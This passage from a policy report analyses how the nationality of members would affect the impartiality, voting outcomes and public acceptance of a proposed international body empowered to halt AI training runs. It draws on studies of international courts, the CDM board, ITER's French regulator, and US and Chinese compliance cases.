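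Dyevre counts only decisions on which the judges divided, which overstates how much politics shapes the court's work as a whole. The pattern could also reflect honest differences in legal training and outlook. Earlier work was less clear. Posner and de Figueiredo found no significant effect of membership in NATO, the Western military alliance. Ma and Guo found none for similarity in wealth or democracy once they controlled for nationality, though with 18 cases they could have missed a moderate one. They did conclude that judges favour states that share their country's main language, but the evidence is only a few votes, and the effect appears for respondents (11 votes of 14) and not for applicants (7 of 16).

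Dyevre's result is the most troubling of these for the founders of a safety body, because third-state members are supposed to be the ones both rivals can trust. If a Japanese and a Brazilian engineer also see the world somewhat as their foreign ministries do, the choice of third states already decides part of the outcome.

### A technical board with money at stake

A safety body would mostly assess machines rather than interpret treaties as judges do, so a closer comparison is the board that ran the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The scheme let companies earn carbon credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries, and rich countries could buy the credits to meet their own targets. The executive board approved the methods for calculating the cuts and decided on individual projects. Its ten members came from the UN's regional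 groups and other blocs of states, but the rules required them to act in a personal capacity. In this report's terms it was a hybrid design with a hold point, since a project could earn no credits until the board approved it.

Flues, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *What Determines UN Approval of Greenhouse Gas Emission Reduction Projects*, analysed decisions on about 250 methods and about 1,000 projects. They found that political and economic factors affected approval, as did the formal quality of the application. An earlier working paper by the same researchers, *UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects in developing countries* (2008), found that a project had a better chance of approval if a country involved in it had a member on the board. Political factors were clearest in decisions on projects, which were far less transparent than decisions on methods.

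There was no lottery here, so the evidence is weaker than Arias's. Countries with many well-prepared projects may also have worked hardest to get a seat, and statistical controls for quality can't capture every difference. Still, the result is in the direction critics predict, even though the board's members were technically qualified and were deciding technical questions. Members also had little to lose by being lenient, since a doubtful wind farm in India did no harm to the Brazilian member. Members of a safety body would have a stronger reason to resist each other's requests, because an unsafe American training run might do great harm to everyone, but only if they believed in the danger.

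The board did not simply become a club, however. As the number of applications grew, its decisions became stricter.

### Seven seats

How much harm delegates do depends on how many there are, which states they act for and what majority the body needs. Imagine a safety body with two American members, two Chinese members and three from other countries, where four votes are enough to halt a run. The body is examining an American run. Members decide separately, and an independent member votes to halt in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 10% where it is not. These percentages are invented.

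If all seven are independent, the chance that at least four of them vote to halt a dangerous run is 96.7%. This is the sum of 35 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2³ for exactly four votes, 21 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2² for five, 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 for six and 0.8⁷ for seven. Replacing 0.8 with 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.9 gives a 0.3% chance of halting a harmless run.

If the two American members act as delegates and never vote to halt an American run, four of the other five members must agree to halt it, and the body halts only 73.7% of dangerous runs. If the two Chinese members are also delegates and always vote to halt, an order needs only two votes from the three third-state members. It then passes for 89.6% of dangerous runs and 2.8% of harmless ones.

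| How the members vote on an American run | Real dangers halted | Harmless runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| All seven independent | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| Americans never vote to halt, the other five independent | 73.7% | Under 0.1% |
| Americans never, Chinese always, three third-state members independent | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| The same, but one third-state member always follows the United States | 64% | 1% |
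| The same, but one third-state member always follows China | 96% | 19% |

Opposed delegates' votes cancel out, so the three third-state members decide. A panel of only those three, deciding by two votes to one, would stop the same 89.6% of dangerous runs and 2.8% of harmless ones. The four national members may reassure governments or help colleagues understand the machines, but their votes don't change the results. Replacing them with four more independent members would make the body more accurate. If 30 of every 100 runs are dangerous, as in the earlier example, seven independent members would miss one dangerous run and almost never stop a harmless one, while the body with opposed delegates would miss three dangerous runs and stop two harmless ones.

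Partisans do more damage when they are all on one side than when they are on both. With American delegates and no Chinese ones, the body would miss about eight of the 30 dangers. This is an argument for balance, because founders who expect the leading power to send delegates regardless of the rules are better off if its rival sends some too.

The last two rows of the table show the weakness. Once the opposed delegates have cancelled out, a single third-state member who always follows one side moves the result more than either rival's pair of seats appears to. If Washington merely believed that one of the three was China's ally, then on these figures it would expect about 68% of halt orders to concern a real danger, compared with 93% if all three were independent. An American official who wanted to dispute an order could quote Dyevre's findings.

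The example makes two assumptions that favor the larger panel. The first is that members' mistakes are unrelated. Real members would read the same test reports, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and one faulty report could mislead seven people as easily as three. If members always agreed, a panel of independent members would catch 80% of dangers whatever its size. The second assumption is that delegates only vote. International courts usually sit in large, mixed panels because one partisan rarely changes the outcome there. But Dothan warns in *The Motivations of Individual Judges and How They Act as a Group* that judges can form coalitions, so a partisan who could not win alone may win with allies.

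### When the rivals make a deal

Delegates cancel each other out only while they vote on opposite sides. If the United States and China each have a suspect run and agree to spare each other's, all four of their delegates vote to let both runs continue. The three members from third states cannot make a majority of four, however certain they are, so the share of real dangers that the body halts drops from 89.6% to zero.

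Rival states could have reason to cancel both halts, even though each gains when the other has to stop. Two equal halts leave the gap between them unchanged, so cancelling both lets each government avoid paying for idle machines without losing ground to the other. The deal is less attractive if only one side has a run in trouble, or if either government seriously fears an accident, including one in the other's laboratory.

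A government could also offer something unrelated to the decision in exchange for a vote, such as aid, a tariff cut or access to chips. Direct evidence of such deals with international judges is scarce, but Arias found a suggestive pattern in American foreign aid. Between 1995 and 2016, developing countries received about 78% more American aid than expected in years when one of their nationals sat on the Appellate Body. Aid from the European Union showed no such change. Arias compares this with earlier research that found American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

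The aid figures do not show that any ruling changed. If the money was meant to win appeals, it achieved little, since the United States won only one claim in seven when no American was on the panel. The aid may have won goodwill on other questions, or gone to countries that were becoming more prominent for the same reasons they won the seat. Still, aid could plausibly have influenced rulings through members' home governments, because most members of the Appellate Body went on living and working in their home countries, where a displeased government could affect their careers.

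On the seven-seat body, such offers would probably go to the third-state members, since they hold the deciding votes. Washington could block any halt by persuading just two of the three to vote with its own delegates, and by the figures in the table, persuading even one would help it considerably. China could make the same members offers to vote the other way, and a small country might find that its seat on an AI safety body was worth more in a trade than anything else it had.

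### When nobody can decide

Studies of court voting are little help with deadlock, because courts decide by majority and usually have a way to break a tie. A political body may have neither. The leading powers might accept a safety body only if a halt requires the separate support of the American, Chinese and third-state members. If the American delegates never voted to halt an American run, no order against one could pass.

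The rule does harm even when no member acts as a delegate. Suppose all seven members are independent again, and a bloc supports a halt when both of its members do, or when two of the three do for the third states. The chance that all three blocs support halting a real danger is 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.896, or about 37%. By simple majority, the same seven members would catch 96.7% of real dangers.

At a hold point, the bloc rule has the opposite effect. If every bloc must approve, Chinese delegates who always refuse can keep any American run from starting, dangerous or not. With seven independent members, the rule would let through almost no dangerous runs, but it would also block about 36% of harmless ones. A government that demands a bloc veto over halt orders might therefore want to consider how its rival would use the same veto at a hold point. Both powers might settle for a bloc veto over halt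 orders and a majority vote at hold points, or agree to have no hold points.

Delay can have the same effect as a veto. Members can ask for another test, a translation or time to consult their capital without voting against a halt, and the run continues while they wait. They can also block a halt by staying away, if the rules require members from every bloc to be present before the body may act. The United States stopped the Appellate Body in a different way, by refusing to fill its seats.

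Founders can at least set a rule for breaking ties, such as a three-to-three split on a six-member body. The ICJ gives its president a casting vote. In 1966 the court split seven to seven on a complaint by Ethiopia and Liberia about South Africa's rule over South West Africa, now Namibia, and its Australian president, Percy Spender, cast the deciding vote in South Africa's favour. On a safety body with evenly balanced blocs, a casting vote would let the chair break ties between them, and neither Washington nor Beijing would readily accept a chair of the other's nationality.

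## Do national judges make international courts more acceptable?

The best experiment on how a judge's nationality affects public opinion also involves a president's casting vote. Han and Li (2024), in *Erosion of International Organizations' Legitimacy under Superpower Rivalry*, told Americans that the president of the ICJ had broken a tie against the United States, and varied the president's nationality. Their results support the fear that a rival's member can make a body less acceptable. The evidence that a state's own member makes it more acceptable is much weaker.

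### A tie broken by a rival

In August 2020 Han and Li asked 1,451 Americans to imagine that another country had sued the United States for breaking international law. In the scenario, the judges split seven to seven, and the court's president cast the deciding vote against the United States. One group read nothing about the president's nationality. A second read that the president was Chinese and saw a photograph of the court's Chinese judge. For a third group, the president's country was chosen at random from Jamaica, Japan, Russia, Uganda and the United Kingdom.

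Respondents then rated their agreement with four statements: that the court should go on making rulings, that it was necessary, that it served an important role, and that they sympathised with its goals. Han and Li combined the answers into a score for perceived legitimacy. A Chinese president lowered the average score by 7.4 points on a 100-point scale. Presidents from the other five countries, including Russia, made no measurable difference. The Russian result is less certain than the Chinese one because five nationalities shared a single group, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

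Han and Li calculate that the Chinese president would not change the answers of people who fully agreed with all four statements, but would lead those who only "somewhat agreed" to mildly disagree with one or two of them. But the share of respondents with very high scores was nearly half as large when the president was Chinese, which suggests that some of the court's firm supporters became less supportive too. The size of the effect did not depend on party, age, education or income.

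Han and Li repeated the experiment in April 2021, after Joe Biden had become president, and found a drop of the same size among 659 Americans. They also ran a version in Britain, where 667 people read that the United Kingdom had lost. A Chinese president made no difference there, although British opinion of China had also worsened. Han and Li conclude that Americans were reacting to a rival for world leadership, not just to a country they disliked.

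Respondents also answered three questions about possible reasons for the drop: whether the ruling was fair, whether the court was undemocratic, and whether it should be allowed to tell the United States what to do. Han and Li attribute an estimated 34% of the drop, or about 2.5 of the 7.4 points, to doubts about fairness. They attribute 25% to the belief that the court was undemocratic and 24% to the objection to its telling the United States what to do, on weaker evidence. These shares come from three separate calculations and can't be added together. Respondents also rated the court before they rated the ruling, so some may have called the ruling unfair because they had already turned against the court.

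Han and Li warn that a Chinese judge who breaks a tie against the United States is likely to shift opinion much more easily than a Chinese national who only sits on a board. They also suspect that the stakes could be higher in security and economic bodies, especially where the rival holds a veto. An AI safety body would come close to that description. However, none of the four statements is about whether the United States should obey the ruling. The score measures support for having the court at all, which is closer to joining a safety body than to obeying one.

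### Vetoes from friends and rivals

Han and Li cite two earlier studies as showing that Americans are less receptive to Russian and Chinese vetoes in the UN Security Council of American military action than to vetoes by American allies. At least one of these studies concerns a different public, since Tago (2015) presents *Ignore the vetoes and forget about coalitions of the willing* as an experiment in Japan. In the other, *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, Matsumura and Tago (2019) argue that a British or French veto gives the public valuable information for deciding whether to support an American military action.

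Calvert's argument about like-minded advisers explains why. Everyone expects Russia to oppose an American war, so the public learns little from a Russian veto. A British veto is a surprise, and people may reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the plan. If a veto from a friendly foreign state can make people doubt an American war, a British engineer's vote might make Washington doubt the safety of an American training run, and the United States would then have less need of an American member. China would probably find it harder to name a foreigner it trusts in this way, because it has fewer close allies with experience of building very large models.

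In another experiment in Japan, UN authorisation made a military action seem more politically legitimate to respondents, but it did not change their views of the action's cost, legality, likely length or outcome. Similarly, people might accept that the safety body was entitled to order a halt to the run and still doubt that the fault was dangerous.

### Losing the case or losing control

Politicians who attack international courts often say that foreign judges should not overrule national ones. If the public shared this objection, a foreign body would be at a disadvantage whatever it decided, and seating some compatriots might reduce that disadvantage. In early 2020, political scientists tested whether people share the objection, with about 3,000 participants in each of Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom.

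Respondents read about a person who challenged a government decision, first in a national court and then in a European one. Depending on the story, the person was a foreign criminal fighting deportation, someone contesting a fine for burning the Quran, or a homeowner resisting eviction after not paying the mortgage. The researchers randomly varied whether the European court agreed with the national court and whether the person won. They asked whether respondents agreed with the final decision, whether the authorities should carry it out, and whether the country should keep accepting the authority of European courts.

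Whether the European court contradicted the national court made little difference. In the deportation story, a contradiction lowered agreement with the decision and support for carrying it out by less than four percentage points. It had no detectable effect on support for European courts in any of the stories. Danes and Britons reacted somewhat more strongly. Across the stories they read, support for carrying out the decision fell by 5 points in Denmark and 3.8 in Britain.

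The result of the case mattered far more. The table shows how much support changed, in percentage points, when the case ended the way most people disliked.

| Unpopular result | Agreement with the decision | Support for carrying it out | Support for European courts' authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign criminal may stay | −46 | −8.5 | −10.4 |
| Quran burner escapes the fine | −22 | −4.2 | −5.3 |
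| Homeowner faces eviction | −24 | −5.5 | −6.1 |

People who described themselves only as nationals, and not as Europeans, trusted European courts less from the start. But a European court that contradicted a national one bothered them no more than it bothered others. In the deportation story, they reacted more strongly than other respondents to the foreigner's victory, even when a national court had made the decision alone.

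The difference between the first two columns is encouraging for a halt order. Many people who rejected a decision still thought that the authorities should carry it out, which is close to what the safety body would need from the American public. The evidence also counts against the idea that people reject a foreign body merely because it is foreign. It is weaker evidence about a bench that includes a rival, because respondents read only of "a European court" and few would have imagined an enemy on it. The stories were also about human rights, and the researchers accept that people may guard national authority more closely when national security is at stake. An American government would describe its largest training run as a matter of national security.

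In a nationally representative experiment, Carrington and Sigsworth (2021, *Home-State Interest, Nationalism, and the Legitimacy of the International Criminal Court*) also found that British citizens' views of the court's legitimacy depended strongly on whether they thought it served or harmed Britain's interests. The strength of this effect varied with how nationalist they were. A halt order harms the home state's interests almost by definition, unless citizens believe the accident it prevents would have harmed them more.

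A finding from Germany suggests that who delivers a ruling may affect support for it even where the judges' nationality does not. Respondents were more willing to support a ruling on European Union law when the German Constitutional Court delivered it, following the EU court's interpretation, than when the EU court decided the case directly. This held only for people who trusted their own courts more than the EU's. By analogy, some Americans might accept a halt more readily if an American regulator announced it on the international body's advice, which would not require an American seat on the body.

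### Local judges after atrocities

Some criminal courts set up after mass violence had local judges and others did not, which allows a rough comparison. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and for Rwanda, created in 1993 and 1994, had no judges from the countries concerned. Muhamed Sacirbey, Bosnia's ambassador to the UN, complained that Muslims made up most of the victims but had nobody on the Yugoslav tribunal. Later hybrid tribunals mixed local and foreign judges. Sierra Leone's government appointed one of the three trial judges and two of the five appeal judges at its Special Court, and Cambodian judges formed the majority at the court that tried leaders of the Khmer Rouge.

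The hybrid courts seem to have been more popular than the Yugoslav tribunal. In a 2010 survey, 83% of Cambodians thought that their court should be involved in responding to the Khmer Rouge's crimes. Surveys in Sierra Leone also found less hostility to its court than the Yugoslav tribunal faced. Support for the Yugoslav tribunal in 2008 was 42% in Bosnia, 25% in Croatia and 19% in Serbia.

Advocates of local judges argue that people are more likely to trust a court that reflects their society. Comparing the courts in Cambodia and Sierra Leone with the Yugoslav tribunal gives weak evidence for this, because the courts differed in many other ways. The governments of Cambodia and Sierra Leone had agreed to their courts, which sat in those countries, while the Yugoslav tribunal sat in The Hague and was slow to translate its work into local languages. The Khmer Rouge also killed mostly people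 of their own ethnic group, so their trials did not set one people against another, as the Yugoslav trials did.

In the survey of the Yugoslav tribunal, support was 68% in Kosovo, more than three times the Serbian figure. Neither place had a judge on the bench, so local judges cannot explain the difference. Kosovo's Albanians and the Serbs had fought on opposite sides, and their opinions probably depended on whom the tribunal was prosecuting. The European experiments found the same pattern, with a smaller gap.

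A local judge may also reassure one community and alarm another. A Serbian judge in The Hague might have raised Serbian support but lowered Bosnian support. The same concern led one critic of the Rwandan tribunal to imagine adding both a Hutu judge and a Tutsi judge. Local judges can also bring their government's influence. In Cambodia, the UN feared political manipulation, so the tribunal's rules required at least one foreign judge to agree with any decision by the Cambodian majority.

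People may also see some foreigners as closer to them than others. When the Allies set up the Tokyo tribunal for Japanese war criminals, the American State Department favoured adding judges from India and the Philippines because it expected them to strengthen the court's standing in Asia. For the court in Sierra Leone, the UN was to choose its judges from candidates nominated by states, particularly those in West Africa and the Commonwealth. Some advocates prefer foreign judges who come from the same region, share its legal tradition or speak a local language. On an AI safety body, a Singaporean engineer who reads Chinese and has worked with Chinese laboratories might reassure Beijing more than a Brazilian engineer without that background, although both would be third-state members.

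### The missing experiment

None of this research isolates the effect of adding one's own national. A literature search found no experiment that randomly varied whether a citizen of the respondents' own country sat on an international bench, though one may exist. Han and Li varied only the president's nationality, and their story did not mention how any American judge had voted. A survey experiment in *Does Descriptive Representation Increase Acceptance of Judicial Decisions?* found that sharing a judge's identity can increase people's support for a decision under some conditions. But that experiment concerned how groups within one society see their own courts, and nationality may work differently between states.

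Legal scholars tend to assume that national judges affect how acceptable a court is. Titi (*Nationality and Representation in the Composition of the International Bench*, 2020) argues that a judge's nationality can discredit the judge, if they seem partial to their home state, but can also make the court as a whole more legitimate. This is plausible, but Titi's evidence covers how courts are composed and how judges vote, not whether anyone accepts the courts' rulings more readily.

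Researchers could test this by telling Americans that an international body had ordered a two-month stop to an American training run. Some respondents would read that the body had no American member, some that its American member had voted for the halt, and some that the American had voted against it. If the argument for a national seat is right, acceptance should be highest in the second group. The third group may matter more, however, because a member loyal to the home state, like most party judges at the ICJ, would usually vote against the halt.

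If the body had an American member, its halt orders would therefore often come with an American dissent. If a dissent lowered acceptance by as much as an American vote in favour raised it, having that member would lower acceptance on average. The body could keep individual votes secret, as the Appellate Body did, but then an American vote for a halt could not reassure the public either.

### Seating one's own means seating the rival

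If Washington demands American members, Beijing will demand Chinese ones. The United States then gains its own member but has to accept a Chinese one. Nobody seems to have measured how an American member affects public acceptance, but in Han and Li's experiments, a Chinese member's deciding vote lowered it. Han and Li expect Chinese citizens to react the same way to bodies that the United States appears to control, though they did not test this.

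In the seven-seat body from the earlier example, the three third-state members cannot reach the required four votes on their own. If the two American members never vote to halt an American run, every order halting one would need at least one Chinese vote, and an American politician could truthfully say that the run would have continued without China. The third-state members sitting alone would halt as many dangerous runs as a body with opposed delegates, and no order would depend on a Chinese vote.

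The problem is smaller but remains if all seven members are independent. When the danger is real, the five non-Chinese members would reach four votes 73.7% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the full body. So about a quarter of justified halts would depend on a Chinese vote.

Americans might not react to a Chinese member's vote in a larger majority the way they did to a president who broke a tie alone. The British result also suggests that opinion in third countries would not suffer. But the United States and China could do the most damage to the arrangement by refusing it, and they are also the countries most likely to be offended by each other's presence.

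The body could keep both rivals' nationals out of cases that concern either country. Markovic (2014), in *International Criminal Trials and the Disqualification of Judges*, argues that judges in international criminal courts should not preside over trials for crimes allegedly committed by or against their fellow nationals. The International Criminal Court has no such rule. A Ugandan judge heard an appeal in its case against Ugandan rebel leaders, and in 2012 its judges refused to remove a Nigerian colleague from a case in which 16 of the alleged victims were Nigerian. Two judges would have removed him, partly because of things he had written, but they treated his nationality only as an aggravating factor.

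Titi argues that a court should represent its member states, but that whether a national judge should sit on a particular panel depends on what the court does. Titi doubts that national judges belong on three-member panels that hear disputes between investors and states. On this model, Americans and Chinese could belong to the safety body and help write its standards and choose its staff, while a panel with no American or Chinese members decided whether to halt an American run. The United States would not face a Chinese deciding vote, but it would also lose an American panelist's warning, which it is most likely to believe.

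### From citizens to governments

Most of this evidence comes from citizens who were asked about events in which they had nothing to lose. A government facing a halt order knows more and has more at stake. Han and Li argue that citizens use a judge's nationality as a shortcut because they know little about how the court works. Officials can read the test results and question the safety body's engineers, so they should need the shortcut less. They may still rely on nationality when the evidence is secret or comes from a rival's laboratory. American officials already object to the number of Chinese nationals in senior UN posts.

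Public opinion can also limit what governments do. Voeten, who found little sign of geopolitical loyalty among European human rights judges, argues that strong public support for a court may make it harder for an elected government to undermine it after a controversial ruling. But he notes that early studies found that most people who trusted international courts did so only weakly, and based that trust on their general attitudes to law and international institutions. Such support might not restrain a government that stands to lose billions of dollars and part of its technological lead. The argument also applies less directly to China, where leaders do not face competitive elections.

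Officials and other influential people have been surveyed less often. *Between Contestation and Support* (Stappert and Verhaegen, 2024) draws on interviews with 722 leading figures in government, party politics, business, the media, research and civil society, conducted between 2017 and 2019 in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Respondents rated their confidence in the International Criminal Court from 0 to 3. The average was highest in Germany (2.5), a leading supporter of the court, and lowest in South Africa (1.2), which had tried to leave. It was 1.6 in the United States and 1.4 in Russia, neither of which was a member.

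Among these elites, the best individual predictor of confidence in the court was confidence in the UN. Confidence in their own country's courts had no consistent effect, although it had one among the general public. If elites judge a new international body by the organizations it is tied to, their views of the UN would shape their views of an AI safety body attached to it before they considered its membership. Stappert and Verhaegen did not ask about the nationality of judges, and they chose their respondents by quota, so the averages describe the people interviewed rather than each country's whole elite.

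Evidence from the Philippines suggests that leaders can shape the opinion that is supposed to restrain them. In March 2018, while the interviews were under way, President Rodrigo Duterte announced that the country would leave the court. Average confidence in the court was 2.0 among the 58 Filipinos interviewed before the announcement and 1.5 among the 55 interviewed afterwards. The drop equals about 15 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice the effect of the Chinese president in Han and Li's study, though the two scales measure different things. The samples are small, and the court had opened a preliminary examination of Duterte's "war on drugs" a month earlier, which may explain part of the change.

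People who support a court in general may also not support it in a particular case. Stappert and Verhaegen describe an earlier experiment in which information about the International Criminal Court increased people's support when it described investigations in the abstract, but not when it named specific ones. Citizens might therefore be comfortable with their government joining a safety body but angry when that body stops a national project.

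The body's composition would probably matter most to an undecided leader. An American president who believed the fault was dangerous could obey the order and accept some loss of public support, even if Chinese members had cast the deciding votes. A president who wanted to defy the order would find those votes useful, because the public would already be inclined to think the decision unfair.

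## Have states obeyed bodies without their nationals, and defied bodies with them?

Governments have obeyed orders to halt from bodies that included none of their nationals, and have defied bodies that included one. A government that defies a ruling often complains about who made it, but that may not be why it refused. The complaint is more likely to be a pretext if the government refused before anyone knew who would sit, if the result would have been the same without the disputed members, or if the government had accepted similar members when it expected to win.

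The cases below are prominent quarrels rather than a sample, so it would be a mistake to count them and declare a winner.

| State and dispute | National or own appointee on the body? | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| Six non-European members of the ITER fusion project, 2022 | No | Obeyed and stayed |
| United States, Nicaragua case, 1984–86 | Yes | Left the case and rejected the judgment |
| United States, Mexican prisoners, 2004 | Yes, and the judge voted against the United States | Tried to comply, then left the protocol behind the case |
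| United States, Appellate Body, 1995–2019 | Yes | Often complied, then disabled the body |
| China, South China Sea, 2016 | No, after declining to appoint anyone | Rejected the award |
| Iran, nuclear inspectors, 2007–25 | No, and it objected to rivals' nationals | Barred some inspectors, then suspended cooperation |
| Libya, Aozou Strip, 1994 | Own appointee, who dissented | Withdrew its troops |
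| Nigeria, Bakassi peninsula, 2002 | Own appointee, who dissented | Protested, then withdrew |

### The French regulator and ITER

ITER's seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU bears 45.6% of the construction cost and the others 9.1% each, mostly by supplying parts, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026). In Article 14 of the agreement they signed in 2006, the members required the project to observe the host state's laws on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. The ITER Organization says in *Rules and regulations* that this is because its work is nuclear. It makes its own rules in other fields.

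The members therefore depend on a French regulator on which they have no seats. It was called ASN until a merger in 2025 and is now ASNR. France authorised the reactor in 2012, and a year later ASN set hold points for key stages of construction. One covers the vacuum vessel, a steel ring that will hold the hot fuel and act as the first barrier against a radioactive release. Perrier (2022) explained on behalf of the project, in *The next step in ITER licensing*, that ITER may not weld together the first two of the ring's nine sections, a step it considers irreversible, until the regulator agrees.

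ITER applied on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to decide. On 25 January 2022 ASN (2022) wrote to ITER's director-general that it could not release the hold point and that assembly could not begin. It listed seven problems, which its annual report later grouped under three headings.

One concerned the concrete slab under the reactor building, which is 120 metres long and 80 metres wide. ITER had changed parts of the design without adding the new weights to its structural model. The model also left out known damage, including places where the slab had come away from the pads that protect it from earthquakes.

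ASN was also not satisfied that ITER could limit people's exposure to radiation. ITER's radiation maps did not properly account for materials gradually becoming radioactive under intense neutron bombardment, and the shielding design was unfinished. Extra shielding would protect workers but add weight to the slab, making the first problem worse. ASN wanted to see a final design that met both requirements before ITER took a step it could not undo.

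ASN's remaining reason was the shape of the vessel. The first two sections to arrive on site did not match their specified dimensions, so ASN had no guarantee that the planned methods for welding them and checking the welds would work. It urged ITER to avoid any work on these sections that would be hard to reverse, and suggested a thorough design review with outside contributors.

### What ITER did next

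Perrier called hold points a customary part of nuclear regulation, described the faults in the sections as limited, and hoped to send the main answers within months. In May 2022 ITER's crews lowered the first module, a vessel section fitted with its magnets and thermal shield, into the reactor pit. They did not weld it to anything, so the project obeyed the order while continuing work up to the prohibited step. ASN mentioned the operation in its annual report without calling it a breach.

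That turned out to be a mistake. By November ITER had also found corrosion cracks in the thermal shields, and it decided to lift the module out and take it apart (World Nuclear News, *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*, 2022). ASN's grounds had included the misshapen sections but not the cracks. ASN accused the project of lacking a safety culture in how it handled such faults. Pietro Barabaschi, who became director-general in 2022, later listed a "renewal of trust with the regulator" among his reforms (Barabaschi, 2025), which suggests that the relationship had deteriorated.

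ITER repaired the edges of the sections by adding metal and machining them back into shape. It also drew up a new schedule in 2024, under which it will prove the reactor's safety in stages, using what it learns in each phase of operation to justify the next. ASN found this suitable for an experimental machine but warned that the project might complete one stage and then fail to show that the next was safe. The members are therefore building a reactor that a French authority may forbid them to run at full power.

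On 14 April 2026, ASNR agreed to remove the ITER vessel from French and European rules for pressure equipment, as the project had wanted for years. Those rules grew out of experience with ordinary nuclear reactors, where water pressure is the main load on the vessel, whereas in ITER the main load comes from electromagnetic forces. The ITER Organization noted in *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) that the vessel is still subject to ASNR's nuclear safety oversight. ASNR may have yielded to a project under pressure to save time, but the technical argument for the change is good, and operators have little reason to argue honestly with a safety body that never changes its mind.

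This decision did not release the hold point. In its report on 2025, ASNR wrote that assembly of the vessel could begin only after it authorised it, and that ITER planned to apply again in 2026. According to Hochwarth (2026), in *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*, ITER had placed six of the nine modules in the pit by the end of July 2026 but had not begun welding the sections together, which will occupy twelve robots for about 30 months. The hold point therefore appears to have still been in force four and a half years after the refusal.

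### How much ITER proves

None of ITER's members has left. In June 2026 their representatives praised the "transparent and technically robust" exchanges with the regulator, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026). Euronews reported in *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) that Russia has kept its role despite EU sanctions. So China, Russia and the United States, which one would expect to be the hardest to satisfy, have for years accepted a halt imposed by a body that includes none of their nationals. This is good evidence against the claim that great powers will never do so.

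But obedience was easier in this case than it would be in the AI example. ASN sent its refusal to an international organisation, not a government. The reactor stands on French soil, and welding without approval would have broken French law. The EU, which includes France, pays almost half the cost, so a delay hurt the regulator's own side most. Nobody had much reason to suspect ASN of holding up the reactor to help a rival. In the AI example, people would doubt whether an American regulator would dare to stop the run, and China and the other partners would probably be glad if it did.

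The ITER members could also check the main facts themselves, because engineers measured the vessel sections with lasers to a precision of 0.05 millimetres. The halt set them back less than its length suggests, because the sections needed repair whatever ASN decided. In February 2022, when ITER still thought the faults were minor, the second module was months from completion, so there was nothing to weld yet. It is harder to say what the members would have done if every part had been ready and their own engineers had unanimously called the machine safe.

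### The United States and the Nicaragua case

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ for arming the Contra rebels and mining its harbours. That November the court decided by 15 votes to 1 that it could hear the case. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, cast the only dissenting vote. On 18 January 1985 the State Department announced that the United States would take no further part. It argued that the court had no jurisdiction and that an armed conflict of this kind was not a matter for judges. It also said that much of its evidence was secret, and that it would not present such material in public or to a court that included two judges from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

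The court would still have upheld its jurisdiction, by 13 votes to 1, without the two judges, Platon Morozov of the Soviet Union and Manfred Lachs of Poland. Both had also sat in 1980, when the United States won its case against Iran over the hostages in the US embassy in Tehran. Washington did not then regard their presence as a reason to stay away. In the final judgment of June 1986, the court rejected the American claim of collective self-defence by 12 votes to 3. The bench no longer had a Soviet judge, and the judges from France, Italy and Norway, all American allies, voted with the majority.

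Still, the objection had some basis. Showing intelligence to a Soviet judge during the Cold War was risky, whereas the hostage case had needed little secret evidence. The American government also cared about the composition of the bench in less hostile cases. When it and Canada took their dispute over fishing grounds in the Gulf of Maine to the ICJ in 1981, they insisted on a chamber of five judges that suited them, from Italy, France, West Germany, the United States and Canada. Both governments accepted the judgment in 1984.

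The court's composition looks like a supporting, and probably sincere, reason for the United States to leave the Nicaragua case, but not the cause. The United States had just lost on jurisdiction, the case attacked a policy that the president cared about, and a bench without the two judges would probably still have ruled against it. In October 1985 the United States also ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, and a year later it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Having an American judge, Schwebel, on the bench did not help the court, because his long dissent gave critics of the judgment an eminent lawyer to cite.

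In 2004 an American judge, Thomas Buergenthal, did vote against the United States. He joined a 14-to-1 ICJ ruling that American authorities had failed to tell 51 Mexicans facing the death penalty about their right to consular help, and that American courts must review their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts in February 2005 to carry out the judgment. Days later his government withdrew from the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not force the states to comply, and Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín.

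Buergenthal's vote may have made Bush's order easier to defend, but it gave Washington little information because the margin was 14 to 1. The American government also had its own reason to comply, since it wanted foreign states to respect the consular rights of American travellers. It still left the court's jurisdiction, even though the American judge had supported the judgment.

### A seat was not enough at the Appellate Body

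The United States had a national on the Appellate Body from its creation in 1995 until December 2019, and for years it mostly accepted the body's rulings. In December 2003, for instance, President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on imported steel after the body ruled against them, although Europe's threat to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports was surely part of the reason.

Washington then used its power over appointments against the body. In 2016 the Obama administration refused to reappoint a South Korean member, Seung Wha Chang, and complained about rulings he had taken part in. The Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017, and the Biden administration continued the policy. American officials objected that the body missed its deadlines, treated its past rulings as precedents and created obligations that governments had never agreed to. They particularly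 resented its rulings against "zeroing", an American method of calculating anti-dumping duties that ignores sales at higher prices.

These complaints are about what the body did, but President Trump also complained about its members. He told an interviewer in 2017 that the United States lost because it had fewer judges than other countries. No country ever had more than one member, so if he was sincere, only an American majority would have satisfied him. Arias found that the United States did much better with an American on the panel. That makes the blockade look even odder, since the United States was disabling a body on which its seat seemed to help it.

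Other explanations fit better. American governments of both parties believed that the rules restrained the United States more than they restrained China. Blocking appointments was also easy, because they needed consensus and no other country could overrule the United States. A safety body whose members could be replaced only by unanimous agreement would be vulnerable in the same way, even if the United States and China were both happy with its first members.

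### China and the South China Sea tribunal

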